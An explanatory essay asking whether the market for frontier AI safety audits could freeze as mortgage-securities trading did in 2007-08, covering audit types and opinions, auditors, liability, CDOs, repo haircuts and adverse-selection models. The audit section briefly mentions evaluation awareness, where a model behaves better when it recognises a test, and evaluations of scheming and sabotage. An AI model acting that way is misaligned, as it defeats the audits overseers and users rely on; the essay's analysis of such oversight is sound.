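# Could the market for AI safety audits freeze as mortgage markets did in 2008?

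## What is a market freeze, and what does an AI safety audit sell?

In a market freeze, trade nearly stops even though some trades would benefit both sides. The term comes from finance. In 2007 and 2008, banks and investment funds held large amounts of securities backed by home loans. Trading in many of these securities almost stopped because buyers and sellers could not agree on their value and the holders would not accept a low price. In principle, the same can happen in any market where the quality of a good is hard to judge.

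Quality is very hard to see in artificial intelligence. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. In an AI safety audit, an outside body examines such a developer's models or practices and reports a conclusion. Demand for audits is rising. Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that six companies have promised the White House that each will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The promise is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the work. Whether the audit market could freeze as mortgage trading did depends partly on what counts as a freeze and partly on what auditors sell.

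### Telling a freeze from a slump, a queue and an empty market

A reservation price is the lowest price a seller will accept or the highest a buyer will pay. A trade is possible when the buyer's is above the seller's, but both depend on what each side believes. Suppose the owner of a bond knows it is sound and won't sell it for less than 90. A buyer would pay 95 if sure of that, but can't tell this bond from the many similar-looking ones that are nearly worthless, so the buyer offers 60 and no sale takes place. A sale at 92 would have left both better off. Lost sales like this distinguish a freeze from a market with no demand.

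Adverse selection can make matters worse. It occurs when sellers withdraw better goods from a market because buyers cannot tell them from worse ones. If buyers offer 60, the owners of sound bonds stop selling, and most of the bonds still for sale are bad. Once buyers realize this, they offer even less.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, see a risk of this among AI developers, because careful developers spend more on safety while less careful ones can make similar claims for less money. Audits are supposed to let outsiders see the difference, but the market for audits can have the same problem. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, says that clients looking for an auditor "can't really tell who's legitimate and who can actually do the work" (quoted in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* by Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent assessment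 of AI). If a developer's customers cannot tell either, a rigorous auditor has a hard time charging more than a lax one.

A market can have few trades or falling prices without being frozen. When prices fall, sellers accept less and trade continues, often briskly. For example, if twenty audit firms competed for six developers, fees might collapse while the number of audits rose.

A queue is different again, because the two sides agree on terms but the suppliers lack the staff. AI auditing may well get one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised workforce is a few hundred full-time staff, and they doubt that outside organisations could supply enough audits straight away if every frontier developer asked for the most demanding grade. More auditors would shorten a queue but wouldn't help in a freeze, when existing auditors are already short of work because the two sides can't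 agree on terms.

A market can freeze only after trade has started, so the mortgage comparison fits poorly where a market never formed. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that frontier AI auditing in their strict sense, with deep access to non-public information, did not yet exist. There was a growing field of looser assessments, and a few early engagements came close to the strict standard. An absence of rigorous audits is therefore weak evidence of a freeze. Better evidence would be a developer and an auditor who had done business before, had the staff to do it again, and stopped because they could no longer agree on terms.

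### Who pays, who reports and who relies

An audit involves three parties. The developer gives the auditor access and usually pays, in money or in kind. The auditor examines the model and reports on it. Relying parties then act on the report, such as a hospital deciding whether to license the model, an insurer, an investor or a regulator.

An AI safety audit sells two goods, information for the developer and credibility with relying parties. As an example of the first, Brundage and colleagues cite the British and American government institutes, which tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. A developer might want that information even if nobody else learned of it. Credibility is the good that could freeze in the way mortgage securities did, because its value depends on the opinion of relying parties who cannot inspect it.

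Outsiders cannot inspect much of the contract either. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers and assessors nearly always work under confidential agreements negotiated one at a time, and outsiders rarely learn the terms on scope, access or the right to publish. The developer can influence all these terms. In one sign of change, the companies in a pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had no right to approve that industry-level report before publication.

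An audit's scope matters as much as candour. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator who tests only what a narrow remit covers and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may provide it. Still, the White House accord does not define an auditor's qualifications, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different worth.

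Price is therefore hard to define in this market. A developer weighs the fee, but also the staff time, the risk of a leak, a possible launch delay and the chance of a bad finding. An auditor weighs its reputation, a possible lawsuit and whether the developer will grant it access again. Each side's reservation price therefore includes items that never appear on an invoice, and for an auditor that takes no fee, it includes nothing else. A freeze in this market might look like a developer that stops granting access or an auditor that declines to sign, rather than missing bids.

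Brundage and colleagues mention other ways to fund audits: payments from insurers or from business customers in high-stakes sectors, a fund controlled by a regulator, and a levy on the industry. They recommend none of these yet, because there is little evidence on how well any of them works.

### Testing a model, reviewing the evidence, checking the practices

People use the term "AI audit" for at least three kinds of work. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN complains in Fathom's article that it is "almost impossible to know what we're actually talking about".

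In the first, the auditor tests the model directly, with tasks the auditor chooses. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, classes this as "robustness", along with adversarial testing, in which the assessor tries to get past a model's safeguards as an attacker would. METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI systems, did this kind of testing when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release.

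An auditor can instead review the developer's own evidence, which the Forum calls confirmation. The auditor may rerun the developer's tests to see whether the results are the same. It may ask whether the tests measure the right thing, since a quiz about pathogens might measure the ability to build a biological weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. Or it may check the whole argument from test results to the decision to release, looking for weak inferences and for places where the developer has treated an absence of evidence as evidence of safety. METR's March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 is an example of confirmation.

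The remaining kind of audit compares the developer's practices with a written standard. It checks, for example, whether the security controls exist, whether anyone looks at the logs, and whether the board hears about incidents. Businesses know this sort of work from SOC 2, a long-established examination of how a company protects data. Desai reports that the American accountants' institute, the AICPA, has joined with the company AIUC to pair SOC 2 with a certification for AI agents that includes quarterly technical tests. This kind of audit is therefore already starting to overlap with model testing.

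Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research, finds it odd that people so often lump together generating facts and analysing evidence, which take different skills. Buck expects that in the period of greatest danger, third parties will produce only a small part of the relevant facts and the company will produce the rest. An organisation that is good at breaking into systems has no special talent for judging a long safety argument, so perhaps separate organisations should do the two jobs.

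An auditor of practices can confirm that a developer followed its procedures without knowing whether the model is dangerous, so doubt about the true risk barely affects that auditor's willingness to sell. Testers and reviewers have to commit to a judgment about the risk, and the limits of current testing make that uncomfortable. The market for their work could therefore freeze while practice checks kept selling, and a simple count of "audits" would not show the difference.

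A relying party would also learn less from what was left. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for an audit that is right about what it examined but wrong about the company as a whole. For example, an audit might correctly find that the flagship product is well controlled but not examine a riskier internal model.

### The four opinions

Financial auditors choose among four standard opinions, each with a fixed meaning. No equivalent set exists for AI audits, but one would not be hard to outline. Brundage and colleagues suggest treating a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks, as the counterpart of a company's financial statements. The auditor would then give an opinion on the claims in the system card.

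| Opinion | For a company's accounts | For a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The accounts are fair in all material respects. | The developer's safety claims hold up, and the auditor saw enough to judge them. |
| Qualified | The accounts are fair except in one limited area, which is wrong or which the auditor could not check. | The claims hold except, for instance, those about safeguards against cyberattacks, which the auditor found overstated or had no means to test. |
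| Adverse | The accounts are so widely wrong that they mislead as a whole. | The safety claims mislead as a whole. |
| Disclaimer | The auditor could not get enough evidence to form an opinion. | The evidence does not allow a conclusion about the claims, in either direction. |

An unqualified opinion of this kind would not certify that a model is safe, because a developer that candidly described a dangerous model could earn one. Much of the public has long misunderstood financial audits in a similar way, believing that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud when the auditor promises only reasonable assurance. To give an opinion on safety itself, an auditor would need a standard that defines what is safe enough, and Brown says in Fathom's article that no hard standard yet defines even what sufficient testing looks like.

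An adverse opinion and a disclaimer are both bad news for the developer, but an auditor needs strong evidence to write an adverse opinion and issues a disclaimer when there is too little evidence to reach a conclusion. The developer may have withheld its records. The evidence can also fall short when the developer has handed over everything and nobody has done anything wrong, because the model may have recognised that it was being tested and behaved better than it would in ordinary use. This problem is known as evaluation awareness.

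AI assessors have no settled way of handling information that developers withhold. Buck describes two options. An assessor can mark a developer down for refusing access, which gives developers a reason to open up but also makes the score easier for them to dismiss. AI Lab Watch, a project that graded developers, at first rated Google poorly on security because the company disclosed so little, and some people at Google DeepMind then said they found the ratings less credible. An assessor can instead publish a best guess, but that rewards companies for staying silent when their record is worse than outsiders suppose. A formal disclaimer would avoid both problems, though it is less clear whether a developer would pay for one.

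Current audits can be vaguer than any of the four. Brown explains that an outside auditor of an AI agent often has to test small components one at a time and then say, "given the sum, we think it's probably safe to use".

### Who supplies audits in 2026

METR is the clearest case of a supplier that refuses fees. It has not taken money from AI companies. It is funded mainly by donations, which it does not accept from employees of frontier AI companies, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. But it uses significant amounts of free model access from AI companies, without which it would have little to assess, and it has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Brundage and colleagues point out that assessors who will need a developer's cooperation again may feel pressure to be lenient, and a policy against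 fees does not remove that pressure.

Apollo Research specialises in testing whether AI models scheme, which means covertly pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, and cited fast-growing market demand for its research and evaluations (Apollo Research, 2026). It says it ran evaluations for all the major developers in 2025. In November 2026 it presented a pilot in which six evaluators spent four months looking at training, evaluations and internal deployment at OpenAI, with public reports. Brundage and colleagues write that AI assessors are usually funded by a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers, and Apollo's new form allows it to rely on developer payments.

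Accounting and security firms routinely charge fees. Some leading developers already hire conventional security auditors for SOC 2 examinations, and Schellman offers accredited AI assurance. The large accounting firms do related work. Smith, Link and colleagues at EY (2026) advise company boards on the accord in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*, though this is quite different from auditing a frontier model. Sullivan, whose own firm sells compliance work, concedes that auditors paid by their clients will always look less than impartial, and wants accreditors to oversee them.

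Governments fund the remaining suppliers. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has much less. Both have tested models before release, but they publish only part of what they find, which limits how far a customer or an insurer can rely on their findings.

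Lawmakers may add another kind of supplier, independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private bodies that a government licenses or approves to audit developers. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the advocacy group the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), lists IVOs among several competing proposals, which range from audits of particular uses of AI to a single official testing body.

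Given this mixture, a shortage of paying clients would hurt Schellman and perhaps Apollo but barely affect METR or the government institutes. A general withdrawal of access would hurt nearly all of them.

### Three markets that could freeze

The market for audits is the most obvious one that could freeze. The market for audited models could also freeze if customers stopped trusting the audit reports and had no other way to tell a safe model from an unsafe one. So could the market for liability insurance, which pays when a model causes harm or when an auditor faces a claim for having passed it.

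Developers sell frontier models today with little or no auditing in the strict sense, so a halt in audits would not by itself stop model sales. That would change if hospitals, banks or government buyers began to require an audit report before signing a contract.

Insurance is the most fragile of the three. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether because the risks are new, poorly understood and potentially catastrophic. By the test above, this looks more like a market that has not formed than one that has frozen. Auditors are hardly better placed, because it is still largely unsettled in law whether the evaluator, the developer or the company using the model must pay if a model passes an evaluation and later does damage. Fathom argues that this open-ended liability discourages auditors from entering the field and gives insurers little basis for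 covering those who do. Brown would like insurance designed for AI auditors to replace the general professional policies they rely on now.

Insurers need data from audits to price a model's risk, but auditors need insurance before they can safely sign a conclusion about that risk. An uninsured auditor has to bear the possible cost of a lawsuit itself, which raises the lowest fee it can accept. For a small firm that could face a claim over a catastrophe, that fee may be more than any developer would plausibly pay.

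## What happened when trading in mortgage securities stopped in 2007 and 2008?

Owners of mortgage securities could get the sort of cover that AI auditors still lack. The insurer AIG and others promised to repay investors for losses on the securities in return for regular payments, according to *The CDO Machine*, a chapter in the final report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up. These contracts, known as credit default swaps, made the securities seem almost free of risk, but trading in the securities still nearly stopped.

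### From home loans to CDOs

Until the early 1970s, American banks usually kept the mortgages they made until the borrowers repaid them. By 1998, lenders were selling 64% of new mortgages to institutions that pooled the loans, according to *Securitization and the Mortgage Crisis* (2010), a preliminary staff report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. These institutions sold investors mortgage-backed securities, which are rights to the borrowers' payments on a pool of home loans.

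Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies the government created to support mortgage lending, guaranteed the payments on the securities they issued. Investors assumed that the government stood behind the guarantee, so they had little reason to study the loans. Private banks' securities usually had no explicit guarantee and often held riskier loans, including subprime mortgages, which go to borrowers with poor credit scores. Private issuers packaged 8% to 12% of new mortgages into securities each year until 2003, and 38% in 2006.

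Private issuers offered no guarantee, but they protected some investors at the expense of others by dividing the claims on each pool into classes called tranches. The senior tranche received the borrowers' payments first, and the most junior tranche took the first losses. The commission's staff give an example in which bonds with the top rating, AAA, make up 92% of the total. They calculate who bears the loss if the pool loses 4% of its value, and the same rule gives the other columns below.

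| Tranche | Share of the bonds | Loss if the pool loses 1% | If it loses 4% | If it loses 5% | If it loses 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 92% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| AA | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| BBB | 4% | 0% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Residual (unrated) | 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Real deals had further cushions, such as pools worth more than the bonds sold against them, so losses reached investors later than they do in the table. But once those cushions ran out, the junior tranches were just as sensitive to losses. In the example, repayment on the BBB tranche falls from full to nothing as losses on the loans rise from 1% to 5%. An investor who could not tell whether the pool would lose 2% or 4% therefore did not know whether that tranche would repay 75 or 25 cents on the dollar.

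BBB tranches were hard to sell, so banks packaged them into a new kind of security, the collateralised debt obligation (CDO). A CDO held junior tranches from many different pools, and its issuer divided the payments on them into new tranches. Most of these new tranches received AAA ratings, although most of the assets behind them had lower ratings. The bankers and rating agencies reasoned that the junior tranches were unlikely to fail at the same time.

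In fact they failed together, because many borrowers in many regions defaulted at once. If every pool behind a CDO lost 4%, the BBB tranches in the example would repay only 25 cents on the dollar. If the CDO's own AAA bonds also made up 92% of its total, their holders would get back about 27 cents on the dollar, even if they received every payment that came in. American financial institutions issued more than $1.4 trillion of CDOs of all kinds from 2004 to 2008, according to the Senate subcommittee report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*.

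### Why a holder could not trace the loans

Buyers of ordinary mortgage-backed securities had some information about the loans. The prospectus described the range of credit scores in the pool, the size of the loans relative to the value of the homes, and where the homes were. The lender usually promised to buy back any loan that did not match its description. But the descriptions could be loose. In a 2006 deal that the commission's staff quote, Goldman Sachs told investors to expect that a substantial portion of the loans would be exceptions to the lender's own guidelines. Investors could not tell from this how risky the exceptions were.

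Tracing the loans behind a CDO was much harder. Each pool held thousands of mortgages, so a CDO with slices of a hundred pools depended on several hundred thousand loans. To value it, an investor had to forecast the losses in each pool and then apply that pool's rules on which investors were paid first. Gorton and Metrick (2012), in *Securitized banking and the run on repo*, write that it could be hard to learn exactly what lay behind each tranche, and that this opacity was a basic feature of securitisation before the crisis, and not only of subprime loans.

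CDOs also bought each other's bonds. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission followed one chain that began with a pool of mortgages in a Citigroup security. A CDO called Kleros Real Estate Funding III bought part of a junior tranche of that security, along with junior tranches of many others. At least half of the bonds Kleros III issued below AAA then went into other CDOs. To find out whether the homeowners were paying, an investor in one of those CDOs had to look through Kleros III and the Citigroup security to the mortgages, and do the same for everything else that either CDO held.

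It was equally hard to tell who would bear the losses. Analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers estimated that $1.8 trillion of private home-loan securities were outstanding in June 2007, with nearly $1.5 trillion of that rated AAA. Another $240 billion was in junior tranches with respectable ratings, and CDOs held $180 billion of it. A range of financial institutions owned the CDOs, and credit default swaps transferred some of the risk to other parties. A bank with few mortgage securities on its books therefore could not easily prove to outsiders that it was safe.

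### The first public price and the first disputes

Until January 2006, outsiders rarely saw the prices at which these securities traded. That month, a group of dealer banks launched the ABX, a set of indices based on credit default swaps. Each index tracked tranches of one rating from 20 subprime securities, and the banks added a new series every six months. Investors could now bet against subprime loans, and everyone could see the indices' prices.

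The index for BBB tranches fell in November 2006, after two rating agencies warned that they might downgrade parts of a single deal. It fell again in December, when two mortgage companies ceased operations. According to *Early 2007*, another chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, the index for the slightly riskier BBB-minus tranches dropped further in January and February 2007 and recovered a little in March. Mortgage companies depended on short-term loans, and their creditors began refusing subprime mortgages as security or lending for only a day at a time. New Century, the lender in the 2006 prospectus, filed for bankruptcy in April.

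At this stage, holders who would accept a loss could often still sell. Goldman Sachs had decided in December 2006 to cut its exposure, and a manager told the sales team to sell "even if you have to take a small loss". The firm also recorded its remaining mortgage securities at values well below those that other companies used. Such markdowns, or reductions in recorded value, could spread because dealers' valuations fed into surveys that other firms used to value similar assets.

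Valuations could differ widely, as they did at two hedge funds run by the investment bank Bear Stearns. The funds held large amounts of subprime CDOs and used the average of dealers' quotes to value assets that seldom traded. In spring 2007 their manager, Ralph Cioffi, disputed the quotes from Goldman Sachs and three other banks. He asked to use his team's own model, which implied smaller losses than Goldman's prices did. In June the pricing committee refused and kept the dealers' average.

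The argument mattered because the funds had borrowed against their CDOs, and lenders could demand more collateral whenever the recorded value fell. JP Morgan had already told Bear Stearns in April that it would do so. Investors were also withdrawing money, and both funds failed that summer. By then, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, trades were scarce and prices were hard to set.

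### August 2007: funds that nobody could value

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas suspended three investment funds, so investors could neither put money in nor take it out. It said trading in parts of the American market had dried up so completely that it could not value certain assets fairly "regardless of their quality or credit rating" (BNP Paribas (2007)). This was close to an auditor's disclaimer of opinion, because the bank did not say that the assets were bad.

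On 27 July there was still enough trading for the bank to reassure investors about the funds. According to a BNP Paribas document on the episode, subprime securities made up 35% of the funds' assets of about €2 billion. All had one of the top two ratings, and none had defaulted or been downgraded. The International Business Times' *BNP freezes $2.2 bln of funds over subprime* reported that by 7 August the funds had shrunk from €2.075 billion to €1.593 billion, mostly because investors had pulled out. If the bank had kept paying withdrawals at a doubtful price, investors who left early might have gained at the expense of those who stayed.

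The funds reopened at the end of the month. The bank revalued them by combining several methods, using market indices where it could and allowing for the difficulty of selling (BNP Paribas). One €640 million fund was worth only 1.21% less than on 7 August. BNP Paribas presented this as further proof of the quality of its assets, which is too strong because the new values were partly estimates rather than prices that buyers had paid. But investors could now withdraw their money at those values, so the three-week stoppage seems out of proportion to any loss the bank could measure.

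Other lenders reacted at once, especially in the market for asset-backed commercial paper, which is short-term debt issued by vehicles that banks set up to hold mortgage securities and other long-term assets. The vehicles had to keep selling new paper to repay the old. Within a few days of the suspension, the interest rate on the paper rose by more than a percentage point relative to the main American policy rate (Acharya, Afonso and Kovner, 2013), and many vehicles struggled to renew their borrowing. In many cases the sponsoring banks had to take the assets back onto their own books.

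The amount of this commercial paper outstanding in the United States fell by $238 billion, or 20%, in the five weeks to mid-September, according to a bank report cited by the newspaper Investment Executive. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, in a passage that Crane Data reproduces, describes 36 structured investment vehicles, a related type of fund, with almost $400 billion in total. Most had little subprime exposure and had come through earlier credit crises, but the trouble in August hit them too.

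### 2008: failed auctions and a sale at 22 cents

In February 2008 trading stopped in auction-rate securities, a market worth roughly $330 billion with no direct link to subprime loans. These securities were long-term bonds, many of them issued by American cities, hospitals and student lenders. An auction every few weeks reset the interest rate and let holders sell, so companies and wealthy individuals treated the bonds almost like cash.

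An auction failed if there were fewer bids than bonds for sale. That had rarely happened, because the banks that ran the auctions routinely bid for any leftover bonds. In mid-February 2008, with their own finances under strain, the banks largely stopped bidding, and hundreds of auctions failed within days. Holders had to keep their bonds, and issuers had to pay the rate their contracts set for failed auctions, which was sometimes very high. Most issuers were still paying their debts. Years of successful auctions had shown very little about how many independent buyers there were.

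Some holders of CDOs eventually sold them for far less than they had seemed worth a year earlier. On 28 July 2008 the investment bank Merrill Lynch agreed to sell CDOs with a face value of $30.6 billion to an affiliate of Lone Star, a private investment firm. The price was $6.7 billion, or about 22 cents on the dollar. These were "super senior" bonds, supposedly safer than AAA. Merrill had valued them at $11.1 billion, or about 36 cents on the dollar, a month before (Merrill Lynch (2008)). The sale added $4.4 billion to its losses, and on the day it announced the deal it began to raise $8.5 billion by selling new shares.

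Lone Star put less than 6 cents per dollar of face value at risk, rather than 22, because Merrill agreed to lend about 75% of the price, or roughly $5 billion. That left Lone Star to find about $1.7 billion. If the loan wasn't repaid, Merrill could claim only the CDOs, because the entity that bought them would own nothing else. Lone Star would keep the gain if the CDOs recovered, while Merrill would bear most of the loss if they became worthless. A buyer paying entirely in cash would presumably have offered less.

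### The run on repo

The investment banks that made and traded these securities also borrowed against them through repurchase agreements, or repos, which are short-term loans secured on bonds. The bank sells a bond to a lender and agrees to buy it back at a slightly higher price, often the next day. In an example from Gorton and Metrick, a bank sells a bond worth $100 for $80 and agrees to buy it back for $88. The extra $8 is 10% interest on the $80 loan. The $20 gap between the bond's value and the loan is called the "haircut". If the bank fails, the lender can keep or sell the bond.

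The largest American investment banks financed about half of their assets with repo, and Lehman Brothers had to borrow tens or hundreds of billions of dollars this way every day. A nervous lender could refuse to renew the loan or ask for a bigger haircut. When the haircut on a $100 bond goes from zero to 20%, the bank can borrow only $80 against it and must find the other $20 elsewhere. Gorton and Metrick therefore describe the crisis as a bank run in which repo lenders, rather than depositors, withdrew their money.

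Their evidence comes from the haircuts that one large dealer faced in its dealings with other banks. Before the crisis, all the haircuts were zero. They then rose in a long series of steps during 2007 and 2008. Gorton and Metrick (2010), in *Haircuts*, report these peaks:

| Bonds offered as security | Highest haircut | Cash a bank could borrow on $100 of bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Investment-grade corporate bonds | 2.5% | $97.50 |
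| Securitised loans with no subprime mortgages | 20% | $80 |
| Securities containing subprime mortgages | 100% | Nothing |

A haircut of 100% means that lenders would not accept the securities at all. Why they became so wary of bonds backed by car loans, credit-card debt and student loans is harder to explain. Gorton and Metrick compare this to shoppers who stop buying bagged lettuce after an outbreak of E. coli in bagged spinach. Lenders knew that somebody held bad assets but not who, so they protected themselves against all similar assets.

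Gorton and Metrick's 2012 paper tests this with price data on 392 securitised bonds and related assets. They compare the extra interest that investors demanded on these assets with the ABX, which tracks the subprime market, and with the extra interest banks charged each other for unsecured loans, a sign of how much they feared each other's failure. For assets unrelated to subprime, the extra interest moved with the rate on loans between banks and not with the ABX. They describe this as a correlation, since other bad news could have driven both kinds of extra interest.

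The size of the run is much less certain. Gorton and Metrick suppose a repo market of $10 trillion, in which an average haircut of 20% would leave banks $2 trillion short. The $10 trillion is an estimate, because official figures covered only part of the market. The haircuts come from a single firm, and Gorton and Metrick say they cannot call them representative. Their broader index, which peaked at nearly 50% in late 2008, gives every asset class equal weight and leaves out US government bonds, which banks also borrowed against. Applying a haircut on risky bonds to the whole market could therefore overstate the shortfall considerably.

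Others have made similar complaints. Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Orlov write that people were discussing repo without good data on how much these banks relied on it or how far it shrank. ICMA, a trade association for the bond market, says the calibration of Gorton and Metrick's model is fundamentally flawed. The haircuts are good evidence that at least one important group of lenders stopped accepting subprime securities, but weaker evidence of how much money left the market.

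Banks that lost this funding had to sell assets, often in fire sales, which are forced sales at lower prices than the owners could get if they could wait. Lower prices then reduced what other banks could borrow against similar bonds. Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008. By then, according to a UBS executive cited by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, investors no longer considered secured lending much better than unsecured. Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September, and investors rushed into the safest assets they could find.

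### How far trading fell, and what kept trading

Dealers traded mortgage securities privately, so no public record shows how many changed hands each day before and after August 2007. The best substitute is the number of new securities issued. Private issuers packaged 38% of new mortgages into securities in 2006, but the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff described private issuance of securities backed by home loans as "nearly nonexistent in 2008".

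New issues are an imperfect measure of a freeze because falling house prices would have reduced lending and the supply of new securities even if buyers and sellers had agreed on values. Yet Americans kept taking out mortgages in 2008, and most of those loans still became securities, while lenders and other institutions kept fewer than 20% as whole loans. Private issuance was close to zero, so Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and Ginnie Mae, a federal agency that supports securities backed by government-insured loans, must have accounted for roughly 80% of new mortgages. Investors kept buying securities with payments guaranteed by others, so they did not need to judge the loans themselves. The government made its backing of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac more explicit when it took control of them in September 2008.

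Lenders also continued to accept corporate bonds as security with only a small haircut. Among mortgage securities, the hardest to value suffered the most damage, and the damage lasted long after the panic. The first private deal in two years backed by newly made mortgages came from Citigroup and Redwood Trust in April 2010, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Inside MBS & ABS* (2010), which described the loans behind it as "squeaky-clean".

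## Why did buyers and sellers fail to agree on a price?

Economists have offered four explanations for why many owners of mortgage securities refused every price that buyers would pay. Owners may have known more about the securities than buyers. Both sides may have been better off knowing little about the securities, until bad news ended that ignorance. The losses may have been so unfamiliar that nobody could estimate their probability. Or owners may have had more to gain from keeping a doubtful asset than from selling it at a fair price. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they differ on which side was holding out and whether the low bids were mistaken.

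### Owners who know more than buyers

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to show how hidden knowledge can destroy a market. The argument applies equally to bonds. Suppose there are equal numbers of bonds worth 20, 60 and 100 to their owners, and that each is worth 10% more to a buyer, perhaps because buyers are less short of cash. Every bond ought to be sold, but only the owners can tell which bonds are which.

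A bond picked at random is worth 66 to a buyer (the average of 22, 66 and 110), so nobody will offer more than 66. Owners who value their bonds at 100 won't sell at that price and withdraw. The remaining bonds are worth 44 to a buyer on average, so the best offer falls to 44, and owners who value their bonds at 60 withdraw too. Only the bonds worth 20 to their owners still trade, for between 20 and 22. If all the bonds had traded, the gain would have been 18 on every three bonds, and the market loses 16 of it.

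In Akerlof's own example, no cars sell. The cars range evenly in quality from worthless to excellent, and buyers value each one 50% more than its owner does. At any price, the cars on offer are worth an average of half that price to their owners and three-quarters of it to buyers, so every price is too high for buyers.

Trade suffers far less when sellers are as uninformed as buyers. If the owners can't tell the bonds apart either, they value each one at 60, buyers value it at 66, and all the bonds trade at a price in between. The difficulty of tracing the loans behind a CDO therefore cannot explain the freeze on its own. It must also have left buyers knowing less than sellers, or led buyers to believe that they knew less.

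The largest CDO dealers were well placed to know more than investors. Most had bought mortgage lenders or servicers (the companies that collect borrowers' payments), as Beltran, Cordell and Thomas (2016) point out in *Asymmetric Information and the Death of ABS CDOs*. These dealers could see directly that more borrowers were missing payments after house prices peaked in late 2005. Dealers and the managers they worked with could also put new bonds into a CDO after investors had bought it.

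It is less certain whether dealers exploited this advantage. CDOs from dealers that controlled every step from lending to servicing lost more on average than other dealers' CDOs, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Lemons and CDOs* offers stronger evidence. It covers 528 CDOs issued from 2005 to 2007 and finds that the securities inside them did much worse than comparable securities elsewhere.

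Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, reject the popular story that insiders deceived investors. They argue that investors acted reasonably given their beliefs about house prices, which proved much too optimistic. Their argument may well explain why people bought CDOs in 2006. It is a weaker objection to the claim that hidden knowledge was a cause of the freeze, because the optimism had gone by August 2007, and dealers that had once shared it could still know more than outsiders about their own loans.

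Beltran and colleagues note that the market can close even if few or no sellers are better informed, so long as buyers think they might be. In the three-bond example, suppose a buyer thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the seller knows what the bond is worth. The bond is worth 44 on average if the seller knows and 66 if not, so the buyer will pay about 59. An owner who in fact knows no more than the buyer wants at least 60, so there is no sale.

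Beltran and colleagues then asked how much more owners could know than buyers before trading in real CDOs stopped. They used estimates from March 2011, after most of the losses had happened, of the true worth of 4,865 securities from 672 CDO deals. In their simulation, owners know what each security is worth, while buyers know only its tranche, its rough date of issue, the general type of CDO, and how widely values vary among securities of that description. The table, which covers only the most senior AAA tranches, gives the smallest discount to true worth that owners would have to accept for half of the market by value to trade.

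| Type of CDO | Issued by June 2005 | Issued later |
|---|---|---|
| High-grade (assets rated about A on average) | 32% | 54% |
| Mezzanine (assets rated about BBB on average) | 16% | 68% |

For every other tranche, the discount had to be at least 45%. The three-bond example helps show why the discounts are so large. All three bonds would trade only if owners accepted 40% less than a bond is worth to a buyer. Among the older high-grade securities, those worth up to 90 would sell for 61, and owners would keep any worth more. None of the newer mezzanine securities would trade if the discount were even slightly below 68%.

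Buyers also had to guess how badly an owner needed money. If they knew that an owner had to sell, they could expect some of the securities on offer to be good, but if the owner could wait, they suspected that only bad ones were for sale. When Beltran and colleagues added this uncertainty to the simulation, only the older senior AAA tranches still traded.

The simulation must overstate the owners' advantage, because no dealer in 2007 could know what a CDO would be worth in 2011. But true values varied so widely within each group that a much smaller advantage might have been enough to keep buyers and sellers from agreeing on a price.

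### Ignorance that lasts until bad news

Dealers had most of these advantages in 2006 as well, when CDOs sold easily, so something must have made buyers start to care. Dang, Gorton and Holmström (2020), in *Ignorance, Debt and Financial Crises*, suggest that the reward for investigating changed. Two people can trade a bond quickly if neither has examined it and each knows that the other has no reason to. Debt suits this kind of trade because it pays a fixed sum unless something goes badly wrong, so in good times a closer look would rarely change anyone's mind.

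In an invented example, a bond repays 100 in 99 cases out of 100 and 50 in the other case, so it is worth 99.50 on average. A buyer who pays 99.50 without checking the bond overpays by 49.50 once in a hundred times, an average loss of about 0.50. Checking it properly costs 2, which is more than the buyer would save, so the bond sells unchecked for its full value.

Then bad news about house prices raises the chance of the poor outcome to one in five. The bond is now worth 90 on average. A buyer who pays 90 without checking overpays by 40 one time in five, an average loss of 8, so it is well worth paying 2 to check. But buyers who check will take only the good bonds, and an owner who hasn't checked will be left with the bad ones.

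The owner can avoid this by asking to borrow less. Suppose the owner borrows 60 against the bond and promises to repay 62.50. A lender who doesn't check loses 10 one time in five, or 2 on average. That is no more than the cost of checking, so the loan can go ahead with both sides still ignorant. The news reduced the bond's average value by only about a tenth, but it reduced the cash the owner can raise by two-fifths. If the poor outcome repaid nothing instead of 50, the bond would be worth 80 on average, and the owner could borrow only 10 without giving the lender a reason to check.

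Alternatively, the owner can let the buyer investigate and accept that there may be no deal. Either way, modest news can make trade fall suddenly.

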